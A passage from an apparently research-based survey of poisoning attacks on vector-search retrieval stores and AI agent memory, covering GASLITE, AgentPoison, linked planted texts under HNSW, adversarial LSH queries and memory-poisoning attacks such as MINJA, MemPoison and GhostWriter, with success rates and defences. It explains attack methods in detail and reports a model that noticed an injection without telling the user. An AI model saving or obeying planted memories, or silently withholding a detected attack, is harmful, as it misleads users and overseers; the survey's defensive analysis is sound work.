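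Crafted texts turn up in fewer searches as the store grows. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) planted PoisonedRAG texts written for known questions on a topic, then searched an HNSW index with 5,000 new questions on the same topic. The texts always appeared in the results for the questions they were written for. For the new questions, the retrieval success rate was 90.8% in a store of 10,000 documents and 9.6% in a store of 100,000, where many more real documents competed for the same places. The rate for Topic-FlipRAG, which targets whole topics, fell from 93.7% at 10,000 documents to 9.2% at 500,000. Most personal memory stores hold fewer than 10,000 documents, so the higher rates may be more relevant to them.

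#### A whole topic

GASLITE creates a hub from text. It averages the embeddings of sample questions on a topic to find their centre. It then appends about 100 tokens to a fixed message and keeps replacing them until the embedding of the whole text is as close as possible to that centre. The attacker uses the embedding model's weights to guide the replacements but doesn't need to see the store.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested eight topics on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. They built the texts from half of the questions on each topic and tested them on the other half. With ten texts per topic, at least one reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions on six of the nine models. They also calculated how well vectors placed at the centres would do, as in the Black-Hole Attack, and GASLITE's texts achieved most of that performance. So an attacker with the model's weights can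 often find a text that works nearly as well as an ideal vector, at least for a single topic.

A hub for all questions is harder to make from text. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) introduced texts designed to match a broad range of unseen questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE to craft 100 texts from 25,000 varied questions. On most models, these texts reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of unseen questions. Their calculations suggest that more texts would reach more questions, but GASLITE's results still fall far short of the Black-Hole results, which needed tens of thousands of vectors on a store of that size.

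Some models were much easier to attack than others. Those that give random pairs of texts a high cosine, such as E5, tended to be more vulnerable than those that don't, such as MiniLM. This fits the calculation above, where a² is the average cosine of unrelated texts. The more the embeddings have in common, the smaller the region a hub has to cover. But this is a correlation among a handful of models, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open whether it is causal.

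They also reused ten GASLITE texts, unchanged, against OpenWebUI, a chat application. They hid the texts in a store containing the seven Harry Potter books and asked 20 questions about the main character. The planted texts reached the top three results for 65% of the questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative about him. Without the extra tokens, the attacker's message reached the results for 5% of the questions and changed no answers.

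Attackers may no longer need to know an embedding model's weights. *TROPT* (2026) describes attacks on two models. For the open model E5, the attacker used GASLITE. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which is available only through an online service, the attacker made random changes to texts, sent them to the model and compared the scores. Ten crafted texts among eight million were enough to appear in the results for most unseen questions on one topic. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that another text-based attack was cheap and worked on eight embedding models, including proprietary ones.

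#### A trigger in the query

AgentPoison places its entries far from ordinary queries, whereas a hub sits in the middle, near many of them. The attacker looks for a short phrase that moves any query containing it to an empty region. The planted entries contain the same phrase, so they lie in that region too. Queries without the phrase still retrieve the usual entries, and the agents' accuracy on them fell by less than one percentage point on average.

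Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, a question-answering agent with 10,000 passages and a healthcare agent with 700 experiences. On average, 81.2% of the queries with a trigger returned only planted entries, a stricter test than the retrieval success rate. A trigger phrase fitted to one embedding model often worked on others, including an OpenAI model they could use only as a service.

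The harmful outcome, such as a collision, followed in 62.6% of the tests. Some of these outcomes probably had other causes. With one version of the healthcare agent, an older attack got its entries returned only 9.4% of the time, but the harmful outcome still occurred in 45.8% of tests.

AgentPoison also has demanding conditions, since someone has to put the trigger phrase into the user's query and the attacker has to write entries directly into the store. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, object that attackers can usually only talk to the agent, and that many memory systems extract and rewrite conversations before storing them. The rewriting may drop the trigger or separate it from the harmful content. It would probably also remove the string of odd words at the end of a GASLITE text. Systems that store raw conversation would keep crafted text word for word.

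## How the graph index changes what an attacker can do

Researchers designed most text-based attacks for exact search, which always includes the planted entries in its ranking. An HNSW search can rank a planted entry only if it reaches it. In the five-entry graph from earlier, the search went from E to A to B and stopped without visiting T, the entry nearest to the query. If an attacker had planted T, the attack would have failed.

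In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen and colleagues measured how much the graph index hinders existing attacks. PoisonedRAG did much worse on new questions in larger stores, but they ran that test only under HNSW, so the drop could come from the graph or from competition with more genuine documents.

Their test of Topic-FlipRAG separates the two effects because it used both kinds of search on the same stores. For the questions the attacker had used to build the planted texts, retrieval success was 8.6 percentage points lower under HNSW than under exact search at 500,000 documents, and 17.4 points lower at a million. New questions showed the same trend. The gap consists of planted texts that were similar enough to rank in the top five but that HNSW never reached.

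The graph doesn't hinder every attack. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) aimed ten planted entries at one known question. The entries took all ten top places under exact search and an average of 9.9 in an HNSW index of 100,000 documents. Each had a cosine of about 0.98 with the question, while a genuine document needed only about 0.68 to make the top ten, so a search moving towards the question also reaches the planted entries. The graph hinders attacks more when a few texts must target many different questions, because each text is then further from any one question.

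### A group of linked texts

An attacker who plants several texts can overcome this obstacle, because a search that visits one entry then checks the entries linked to it. Suppose the attacker who planted T adds a second text, P, at (1.2, −0.2). When the builder inserts P, it links P to B, the nearest entry, and to T. The search from E now goes through A, B and P to T, even with ef_search at 1. With k and ef_search both at 2, the search previously returned B and A. It now returns T and P, both planted by the attacker.

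The builder links entries whose embeddings are close together, so texts on a shared subject tend to become neighbours without the attacker editing the graph.

Chen and colleagues built an attack that uses this principle. Most of the planted texts cover different parts of a topic, so that at least one is fairly close to almost any question about it. Two to four others cover what the parts have in common and connect the group. The paper calls these texts Hubs, but none appeared in unusually many nearest-neighbour lists, so they aren't hubs in the sense of the previous section. All the planted texts make the same recommendation, such as payday loans for people in debt.

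The attacker knows that the system uses HNSW but doesn't know the users' questions, the embedding model or the index settings. The attacker also has to get the texts into a public source that the system later copies.

The main test used 5,000 machine-written questions on each of eight topics and a store of up to two million Wikipedia documents. The index used M = 16 and ef_search = 128, and the model received five results.

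| Documents in store | Planted texts | Retrieval success | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 40 | 88.7% | 41.3% | 36.3% |
| 500,000 | 60 | 89.6% | 42.7% | 38.4% |
| 1 million | 40 | 78.1% | 32.8% | 28.6% |
| 1 million | 60 | 79.4% | 34.4% | 30.4% |
| 2 million | 40 | 72.5% | 29.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 million | 60 | 74.0% | 31.3% | 27.6% |

The attack success rate here is the share of answers that make the attacker's recommendation. It equals the retrieval success rate multiplied by the share of those retrievals that sway the model. For Llama, with 40 texts among two million, this is 0.725 × 0.407 = 0.295. Without any retrieved documents, the models mentioned what the attacker recommends in fewer than 1% of answers. PoisonedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, adapted to the same goal, placed texts in the search results for at most 6% of questions at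 two million documents and changed fewer than 2% of answers.

Forty texts are 0.002% of two million documents, while the Black-Hole Attack planted vectors equal to 1% of the store. But that attack targets all queries, and the rates for the forty texts apply only to questions on the attacker's topic.

The attacker did worse on real questions from public datasets, about 77 per topic. At two million documents, retrieval success was 59% to 61% and attack success with Llama was 24% to 26%. The kind of store mattered more, with retrieval success of about 50% in a store of medical abstracts and over 93% in one of environmental health texts. Changing the embedding model lowered retrieval success to between 60% and 69%. Attack success might be lower with a stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B, which are fairly small open models, but retrieval success doesn't depend on the model that writes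 the answer.

Retrieval success differed by at most 0.15 points whether the planted texts were added before the genuine documents, after them, or to a finished index, although insertion order can shift HNSW's ordinary recall by several points. After the team deleted a random half of the 40 planted texts, the remaining 20 were still linked together and still appeared in the results for 60.8% of questions. Several standard defences also failed.

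### How much of this comes from the graph

Most of the attack's success comes from plain similarity. To isolate the graph's effect, Chen and colleagues generated a second set with the same number of texts but no connecting texts. They compared the two sets under exact search and HNSW, with two million documents.

Under exact search, the connecting texts raised retrieval success by 0.69 points with 40 planted texts and by 0.35 points with 60. Under HNSW with ef_search at 16, they raised it from 56.3% to 65.9% with 40 texts, and from 59.6% to 68.5% with 60. Subtracting the gain under exact search leaves about 9 points that come from the graph. At ef_search 256, the same subtraction leaves only 0.71 points with 40 texts and 0.96 with 60.

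Even at ef_search 16, the texts without connectors reached the results for more than half of the questions because they covered the topic well. The links help most when the search stops early, since a search with a long candidate list explores enough of the neighbourhood to find most of the planted texts without connectors. In the larger graph, all 40 planted texts were connected to one another, directly or through other planted texts. A search that reached one of them went on to visit about 26 of the other 39 on average at ef_search 16, and about 37 at 128.

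### What this means for ef_search

Raising ef_search removes the attacker's gain from the connecting texts but doesn't reduce the attack's overall success. With 60 planted texts among two million documents, retrieval success was 68.5% at ef_search 16, 73.8% at 128 and 74.1% at 256. A longer search misses fewer of the true nearest entries, some of which are the attacker's. The Black-Hole Attack is also insensitive to this setting. When Li and colleagues varied ef_search from 16 to 256, the planted vectors' share of the top ten stayed within 10% of the 77% it reached under exact search.

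Lowering ef_search from 256 to 16 would cut the linked attack's retrieval success by about 8% in relative terms, but it would also lower recall of genuine entries. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* reports that an HNSW index with ef_search at 10 had NDCG scores 6% to 18% lower than exact search, depending on the embedding model. In *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search*, setting ef_search equal to k gave average recall of 94% on MS MARCO but only 69% on GloVe word vectors. These stores differ from the one in the attack, so the comparison is rough, but a low ef_search seems to hurt the user at least as much as the attacker.

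It therefore makes sense to choose ef_search for its recall on genuine entries and to deal with planted ones by other means. Many systems set it low by default. In May 2024, the same survey of insertion order and recall listed defaults of 10 in hnswlib, Chroma and Redis, 16 in Faiss, 40 in pgvector, 100 in Weaviate and 128 in Qdrant, though vendors may since have changed them. At 10 or 16, a store shared by many users has poor recall and also gives a linked group of planted entries its largest advantage.

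### Genuine entries pushed out of the results

If p planted texts rank above a genuine entry, that entry reaches the prompt only if it is among the best k − p genuine ones. Exact search would also leave out an entry displaced this way, so the attacker has caused an embedding miss. Increasing k can bring the entry back, but increasing ef_search can't.

In Chen and colleagues' test with 40 planted texts among 500,000 documents, all five retrieved results were planted for 35.4% of questions, so the model had no genuine document to weigh against the attacker's recommendation. Attack success rose steadily with the number of planted texts in the prompt. With two million documents, giving the model three results instead of five lowered retrieval success by about 8 points but attack success by only 2 to 3 points.

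An attacker who knows the question can displace genuine entries more easily. Pathak and Sharma found that each planted entry took one of the ten places in the search results, so ten entries filled them all. They argue that the number needed doesn't grow with the size of the store, because the planted entries compete only with documents near the question. They then wrote the entries as ordinary prose containing a false claim, and these still took all ten places. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, repeated the claim for 88% of the target questions, and never did so without the planted entries.

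Planted texts often displace only part of the evidence. In Sung and colleagues' tests on SciFact, one planted text was enough to put something false in the top ten for every query, and further texts mainly displaced evidence. The share of queries with a relevant document in the top ten fell from 66.3% without planted texts to 54.7% with five per query. The NDCG score, which gives more credit for relevant results near the top, fell much further, from 0.465 to 0.183. So relevant documents often stayed in the top ten, but lower down and alongside false texts. An agent that reads all ten results carefully could still answer correctly, but one that reads only the first three might see no evidence.

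All of these tests used document collections, and there is less evidence from agents' own memories. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack on an agent that looks up records of its past successes by keyword and by embedding. A small set of planted records made up nearly half of what the agent retrieved for ordinary tasks. In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues poisoned the memory systems Mem0 and MemGPT and added up to 500 unrelated records. The larger histories diluted both the poisoned memories and the useful ones, but the corruption rate was still 39% to 44% with 500 records added. On Mem0, searching by embeddings alone, without keyword search, lowered the rate to about 21% and also improved accuracy when nothing was poisoned.

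A store of 500 records is too small for the graph to matter much, as are the stores in the memory benchmarks. The results on linked groups apply, if at all, to stores with hundreds of thousands of entries, such as a memory shared across a company or one that collects large amounts of web text. Nobody seems to have tested them there. Agent memory systems that reduce a text to short extracted facts might also remove the similarities that link the planted documents. Splitting those documents into overlapping chunks didn't weaken the attack, but chunking keeps the original wording.

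A displaced entry remains reachable, and a search for its own text would return it. An attack would be worse if its insertions could cut off a genuine entry so that no query found it. There seems to be no published demonstration of this for HNSW. The closest evidence is Xiao and colleagues' finding, in a test without an attacker, that ordinary deletions and replacements leave some points unreachable.

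### Queries that make a hash index return nothing

An attacker can also search for a query on which the index fails, without changing the store. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) showed how to do this for locality-sensitive hashing, the method that Daliri and colleagues imitated with their Steiner points.

The index stores vectors of zeros and ones, and the distance between two vectors is the number of positions at which they differ. It draws many random hash functions, each of which reads a few fixed positions and puts entries with the same values there into the same bucket. A query is compared only with the entries in its own buckets, one per function. For any query chosen before the hash functions are drawn, if some entry lies within distance r, the index is guaranteed to return an entry within a larger distance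 cr, except with a small probability δ.

The guarantee fails if the attacker can choose each query after seeing the previous answers. Suppose that the attacker's query is close to a stored entry z, and that three hash functions put the two in the same bucket. The attack then works like this:

1. Change the query one position at a time, always moving away from z, until the index stops returning z.
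2. The last change must have hit a position that every function still matching at that moment reads. Go back to the original query and make only that change. At least one of the three functions no longer matches.
3. Repeat. After at most three rounds no function matches.

The final query differs from the original in at most three positions. If it is still within r of z, the index should return z, but it returns nothing. The attacker needs a number of queries proportional to log(cr) × log(1/δ), whereas random guessing takes about 1/δ. If δ is one in a million and cr is 64, the attacker needs roughly a hundred queries, ignoring constants, instead of a million.

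The proof requires an entry with no other entry within 2cr of it, and an index that keeps the same hash functions throughout. The experiments used at most 10,000 points, including images of handwritten digits and records of website visits, where such an entry may not exist. On most of these datasets, the attack reliably found failing queries only at distances well beyond r, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

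An empty result is visible to an agent, although the agent could still take it to mean that nothing is stored. When HNSW misses an entry, it returns a full list, which hides the miss. Even without an attacker, an agent that rewords its question after a failed search is choosing its query based on earlier answers, so the guarantee no longer formally covers it, though this doesn't make the agent likely to hit a bad query by accident.

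*On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) restores the guarantee by keeping many copies of the index, each with its own random functions. Each query consults a few copies, and a differentially private rule adds controlled randomness to the choice of answer, which limits how much the answers reveal about any one copy. Answering T queries takes roughly s√T copies, where s is the largest number of entries within distance cr of any query.

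For 10,000 queries with s at 5, the new method needs about 500 copies, ignoring logarithmic factors. Using a fresh copy for every query would take 10,000, and an older method needs about as many copies as the vectors have dimensions, for instance 768. For a million queries, the new method would need about 5,000 copies, more than the older one.

In a shared agent memory, s could be very large because thousands of users may have nearly identical entries. An attacker who can insert entries could also raise it deliberately. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by letting the attacker choose the whole dataset as well as the queries. One of its methods returns a random choice among all the entries close enough to the query, so the answers reveal little about the hash functions. This method can still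 be slow if far more entries lie within cr than within r. Another method is faster than reading the whole store on any dataset, but it needs extra space that grows with the square root of the number of queries.

Neither defence applies directly to HNSW, because both rely on an index that succeeds with a known probability on any query fixed in advance, and HNSW has no such guarantee.

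## How a false memory gets written through ordinary use

Many of the attacks described so far need write access to the store or to a collection that the system copies. An attacker without that access can still give the agent something to read and hope that the agent itself saves a false claim.

Suppose a shop's web page gets an agent to record that the user prefers the shop's own brand of shoes. The entry does nothing unless it comes up in a later conversation and the model goes along with it. The chances multiply:

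P(attack succeeds) = P(written) × P(retrieved later, given written) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

A genuine fact also has to get past the first two steps. The middle factor covers both whether the entry ranks high enough and whether the index returns it. If an agent always saves the shoe entry but looks it up in only 5% of later conversations, the attack can affect at most 5% of them, however readily the model acts on the entry.

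Published figures are easy to misread because papers use the same name for different factors. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses "attack success rate" for only the first factor, the share of attempts that get a false entry written.

### Four ways into the store

Dash and colleagues consider an outsider who can't talk to the agent, see its memory or choose its model, and who controls only some of the text that it reads. They describe four channels through which such text can become a long-term memory:

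1. **Instruction.** Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as given.
2. **Standing rule.** The system prompt (the developer's permanent instructions to the model) says to save relevant information, and the model judges what counts.
3. **Compaction.** When a conversation gets too long or a session ends, the agent summarises what happened and saves the summary.
4. **Procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent writes up the steps as a reusable skill, which it loads when a similar task comes up.

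They also list nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable.

| Weakness | Where it lies | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so it can take a sentence on a web page for a command | Model | Instruction |
| The model can't reliably tell which source a piece of text came from | Model | Standing rule, compaction |
| The rule about what to save is vague | Prompt | Standing rule |
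| The instructions for summarising don't separate trusted from untrusted text | Prompt | Compaction |
| Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the store | Architecture | Instruction, standing rule, compaction |
| User messages, tool results, documents and old memories share one context | Architecture | Instruction, standing rule, compaction |
| Length triggers compaction, so outside text can influence when it happens | Architecture | Compaction |
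| Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent saves it | Architecture | Procedure |
| The agent keeps refining its procedures and treats any step that ran without an error as confirmed | Architecture | Procedure |

The last weakness can make a false memory worse with use. If an attacker gets a harmful step into a procedure and the step runs without an error, later versions of the procedure build on it.

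### Agents that save and look up more freely

To measure these attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases. In each one, an agent does an everyday task, such as reading a file or an email, and the material contains text from the attacker. A judge model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it does, the agent gets a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether it follows the false entry. The second result therefore depends on both whether the agent retrieves the entry and whether it acts on it.

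They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw doesn't write procedures, so the last row has no figures for it.

| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: then followed | HERMES: written | HERMES: then followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that takes effect when the user gives a routine reply | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
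| Repetition, so that a claim looks important to the summariser | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact that fits the agent's saving rule | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step in a procedure | – | – | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two figures for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

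Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely the agents use memory. HERMES has a more permissive saving rule and compacts its memory at a low threshold of 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, including any false entries. OpenClaw looks up memories only when it calls its search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents built to write and retrieve more freely are proportionally easier to poison. The direction is plausible, but "proportionally" is a strong claim to base on two agents that differ in many ways and run on the same model. In the email, Slack and web cases, the attacker's text also arrived in a block labelled as untrusted data instead of through a real tool call, so the rates in actual use could be quite different.

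### Emails and calendar invitations

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack they call GhostWriter on a personal assistant that handles email and a calendar, and reported the three factors separately. They adapted five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) and gave each a simulated working week of genuine messages and meetings. They then ran 16 attack scenarios, five times each, on four small or inexpensive models. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends the user's message to the attacker.

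The assistants wrote the false information to memory in about 98% of attempts, because they processed every incoming message and most assistants saved it in full or as a summary. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the text more before saving it, sometimes lost the attacker's claim.

With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a related request from the user then retrieved the entry about 94% of the time. With the other two models, Mem0 and ExpeL retrieved it as little as 57% of the time. Across all four models, the assistants acted on the false entry in about 60% of cases on average. ExpeL did so least often, between 28% and 63% of the time depending on the model. It stores past attempts at tasks and treats them as examples, whereas the other systems treat their memories as facts.

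The researchers also tried an ordinary prompt injection, which is text written to make a model obey it on the spot. The assistants saved it about as often as the GhostWriter emails, but it took effect in at most 17% of cases in later sessions, because requests rarely retrieved it. The GhostWriter attacker words an email to resemble requests the user is likely to make. The attacker can measure this resemblance without the victim's embedding model, and used a different one in these tests.

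### Sleeper memories

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested larger models with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. A user asks the assistant about a document that also contains text from the attacker. The assistant saves a false memory, which has no effect until a related conversation. The researchers used one reusable pattern of text, refined by automated search, so the attacker doesn't need to write new text for each document. Some of the false memories, called behaviour entries, concern the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances. Others, called action entries, concern what an agent should do with files, messages or systems.

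The table shows results for assistants in which the model itself decides what to save. The last two columns cover only requests related to the false entry, after it had reached the prompt.

| Model | Behaviour entries written | Action entries written | Behaviour entries used | Action entries acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 79% |
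| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 7% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 81% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 89% | 85% | 80% |

The paper's best-known figures are 99.8% written, 94% to 98% retrieved and 60% to 89% acted on. They can't be multiplied to get an overall rate because they come from different conditions. The 99.8% is for GPT-5.5 and behaviour entries, while the other two ranges are for action entries and related requests. The researchers also put the entries into the stores themselves for the retrieval and action tests, because a model that rarely saved any would have left too few cases to measure.

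Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated how often a single attack succeeded end to end. For related requests, it succeeded in 41% to 74% of cases with behaviour entries and 3% to 66% with action entries, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1% with behaviour entries and 5% with action entries.

Those end-to-end rates assume that a language model picks the relevant memories from the whole list. A vector search behaves differently because it always returns k entries, however poor the match. Pulipaka and colleagues tested one on stores of 40 to 60 entries. With k at 5, it retrieved the false behaviour entries for only 3% to 6% of unrelated requests, but with k at 15 it did so for 34% to 44%. It retrieved action entries for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests even with k at 5. A request to do something probably resembles any entry about how to do things more than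 it does the ordinary personal memories in the store. The false entry is then a hub for such requests, although nobody optimised it to match them all. The researchers estimate that, with vector search, up to 27.5% of attacks with action entries would succeed on unrelated requests.

In some products, a separate program writes the memories after each exchange. In the version the paper tested, this program received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false claim had to get into the reply first. With this setup, the share of action entries written with GPT-5.5 fell from 92% to 47%. Given the same replies from GPT-5.4, the program saved the false memory 76% of the time when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 27% of the time when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

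When an attempt failed, the user often didn't learn that anything had happened. In cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing, it openly refused 42% of the time with behaviour entries and 61% of the time with action entries. The other models mostly ignored the text and answered the question. Excerpts from GPT-5.5's reasoning show that it recognised one such attempt but didn't tell the user.

### Attackers who can only talk to the agent

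Some agents share one memory among many users. Anthropic's Claude Tag, for example, serves everyone in a Slack channel and builds up context from it. Anyone who can post there, including someone who has taken over a member's account, may be able to influence what the agent later tells the others.

MINJA, a 2025 attack, uses only ordinary queries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on an agent that looks up hospital records and saves past queries as examples. The attacker asks about one patient and adds a plausible reason for using another patient's records, and the agent saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the query with less and less of the added reasoning, until the saved example looks normal. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent finds the example and may follow it.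 MINJA's designers reported that they got entries into memory in over 95% of attempts and changed over 70% of the answers on most datasets.

Those tests assumed that the agent saves users' words more or less unchanged. In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues tried existing attacks on three systems that extract and rewrite facts (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0), each holding 2,000 genuine entries. MINJA and AgentPoison changed between 0% and 31% of the targeted answers. The extraction step often separated AgentPoison's trigger from the false claim, and it cut or broke up MINJA's chain of reasoning.

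MemPoison gets its trigger through extraction by making it look like a name and making the claim depend on that name, so a system that keeps the claim tends to keep the trigger too. The three systems saved both together in 91% to 100% of attempts. The entry was the top result for 79% to 98% of questions that contained the trigger, and it changed 77% to 95% of the answers to those questions. The attack still needs the trigger in the question, so the attacker has to hide it in something the user asks the agent to read, or guess a phrase the user will type.

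The same experiment shows how much retrieval matters. When the researchers entered the false claim without any trigger, the systems saved it in 87% to 100% of attempts, but it was never the top result for the test questions and changed no answers.

#### Refusing to save and refusing to use

Wang and colleagues also tried MemPoison through the normal chat window of Hermes Agent, where the same model decides what to save and later answers the user. The attack worked in 96% to 100% of cases with four of the seven models, 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71% with GPT-5.4. With Claude Opus 4.6 it worked in 12%, because that model saved the false entry only 20% of the time. But when Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions and a separate memory system saved the memories, the attack worked 88% of the time.

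Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern in Pulipaka and colleagues' figures. It saved only 7% of the false action entries, but it acted on 60% of them in related tasks when they were already in its memory. Both models were much better at refusing to save a false memory than at avoiding acting on one already stored. A developer who pairs a cautious model with a cheaper one that reads the raw conversation and writes the memories may therefore lose most of the protection. In the study's set-up, the program that wrote memories saw only the question and the reply, and Claude's rate stayed low, at 5.5%, presumably because its replies rarely repeated the false claim.

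### Competition from genuine memories

Sunil and colleagues argue that MINJA's reported success depends on idealised conditions, especially a nearly empty memory. They tested MINJA on a health-record agent with 50 differently worded attacks, each meant to make the agent return another patient's data. The agent retrieved three examples per question.

With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the agent started with six genuine examples, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 7% and 0%.

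The two models resisted the attack for different reasons. With GPT-4o-mini, the paper's injection success rate fell from 100% to 27%, because genuine examples that named the patient replaced the false ones. With Llama, injection still succeeded almost every time, but the model followed the pattern of the genuine examples. Increasing the attack queries from two to four made little difference.

This is good evidence that tests on an empty store overstate the danger, but it is little help in judging how safe a typical store is. The experiment used one pair of patients and two small models. The agent compared questions using edit distance rather than embeddings. Edit distance counts how many characters differ, and the false examples mention a second patient's number, so they differ more from the doctor's question than a genuine example does. Embeddings might not separate false examples from genuine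 ones as well.

A trigger can also overcome competition from genuine entries. Wang and colleagues increased the number of genuine entries from 1,000 to 7,000, and a single false entry was still the top result for over 95% of questions containing the trigger. Like AgentPoison's trigger, this one moves the question away from the genuine entries.

### One poisoned observation over many sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows a piece of attacker text through each of 155 task sequences, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack and run to as many as 60 sessions. The text appears once, at the end of one tool result, usually in the first session. Each session starts with only the user's request and whatever the memory system retrieves, and the system saves a record when the session ends. The attacker's aims are simple, such as getting the agent to send a particular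 email, make a small payment or recommend a certain hotel.

The table shows the share of later tasks in which the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, did what the attacker wanted. For the third column, another model used feedback from practice runs to rewrite the attacker's text to suit each memory system. The last two columns come from sequences that mix all four kinds of task, and for the last column the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations.

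| Memory system | One kind of task, plain text | One kind of task, tuned text | Mixed tasks | Mixed tasks, earlier conversations in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 21% | 44% | 8% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 14% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 6% | 3% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 8% | 5% |

Four of the five systems stored the plain text, at least in part, in about 98% of runs, and Mem0 did so in 61%. The systems differed more in retrieval. A-Mem returned the attacker's content in 90% of later tasks and Graphiti in 33%. Graphiti stores the full record of a session but searches only the facts it has extracted from it, and in a banking run that the team inspected, those facts did not include the attacker's instruction. When the content did reach the prompt, the model followed it about a quarter of the time, and 14% of the time with Mem0.

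Tuning mostly affected this last step. In Letta, it raised the share of later tasks that retrieved the content only from 65% to 72%, but it raised how often the model then followed that content from 24% to 64%.

#### How false entries multiply

An agent that obeys a false entry may create more of them. After it sends the email, the memory system saves a record of the session, which also contains the attacker's instruction. Later searches can return the original, the copy or both. Among Letta sessions that retrieved the attacker's content, the share that got both an original and a copy rose from 21% before tuning to 53% after. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories make the instruction look like an established practice.

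In the mixed sequences, the effect faded over time in four of the systems but not in Letta. There, it appeared in about 15% of tasks both in the first ten sessions after the attack and more than 30 sessions later. Letta includes a block of core memory in every prompt, so an entry in that block doesn't have to be retrieved by a search.

#### What earlier conversations change

Existing memories made the attacker's content less likely to be retrieved later, but no harder to plant. Adding the 48 earlier conversations left the share of successful writes about the same in every system. Retrieval fell from 70% to 38% of later tasks in A-Mem, and from 74% to 44% in Memora. When the content was retrieved, agents in both systems followed it about as often as before, roughly 12% of the time. In Letta, retrieval fell from 56% to 8% and the agent never did what the attacker wanted, perhaps because the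 existing memories affected what the system put into its core block. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that existing memories made little difference to whether most models saved a false one.

A low rate per task can still affect many runs. In Memora, with the earlier conversations in memory, 5.3% of later tasks had the outcome the attacker wanted, but 45% of runs had at least one such task. If each task had carried an independent 5.3% chance, about 59% of runs would have been affected, given their lengths, so the harm is somewhat concentrated in certain runs.

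The attack also worsened ordinary recall in agents using A-Mem, Graphiti and Mem0. After these runs, they correctly answered fewer questions about the earlier conversations than they did without the attack.

All of these experiments used small stores. Pulipaka and colleagues' vector search covered at most 60 entries, and Wang and colleagues' largest test had about 8,000. Index misses are rare at that size, so the retrieval rates depend on how high the false entries rank and whether the system searches at all. There is no comparable test on a store with millions of entries.

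### Outside the laboratory

Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in their simulations, so the result shows that the simulated assistants behave much like the real ones, but it doesn't mean that 96% of attacks on Claude would succeed. In the simulations, Claude saved 64% of the behaviour entries and 7% of the action entries.

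Dash and colleagues point to three earlier cases in commercial systems: Google's Gemini (Rehberger, 2025), Amazon Bedrock (Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, 2025) and Microsoft Azure (Microsoft's Defender security researchers, 2026). Pulipaka and colleagues cite Microsoft's report, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, for the planting of lasting recommendations in an assistant's memory. This is close to the shoe shop example and has a commercial motive. None of these papers estimates how often anyone does this to real users.

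## Whether agents notice wrong or incomplete recall

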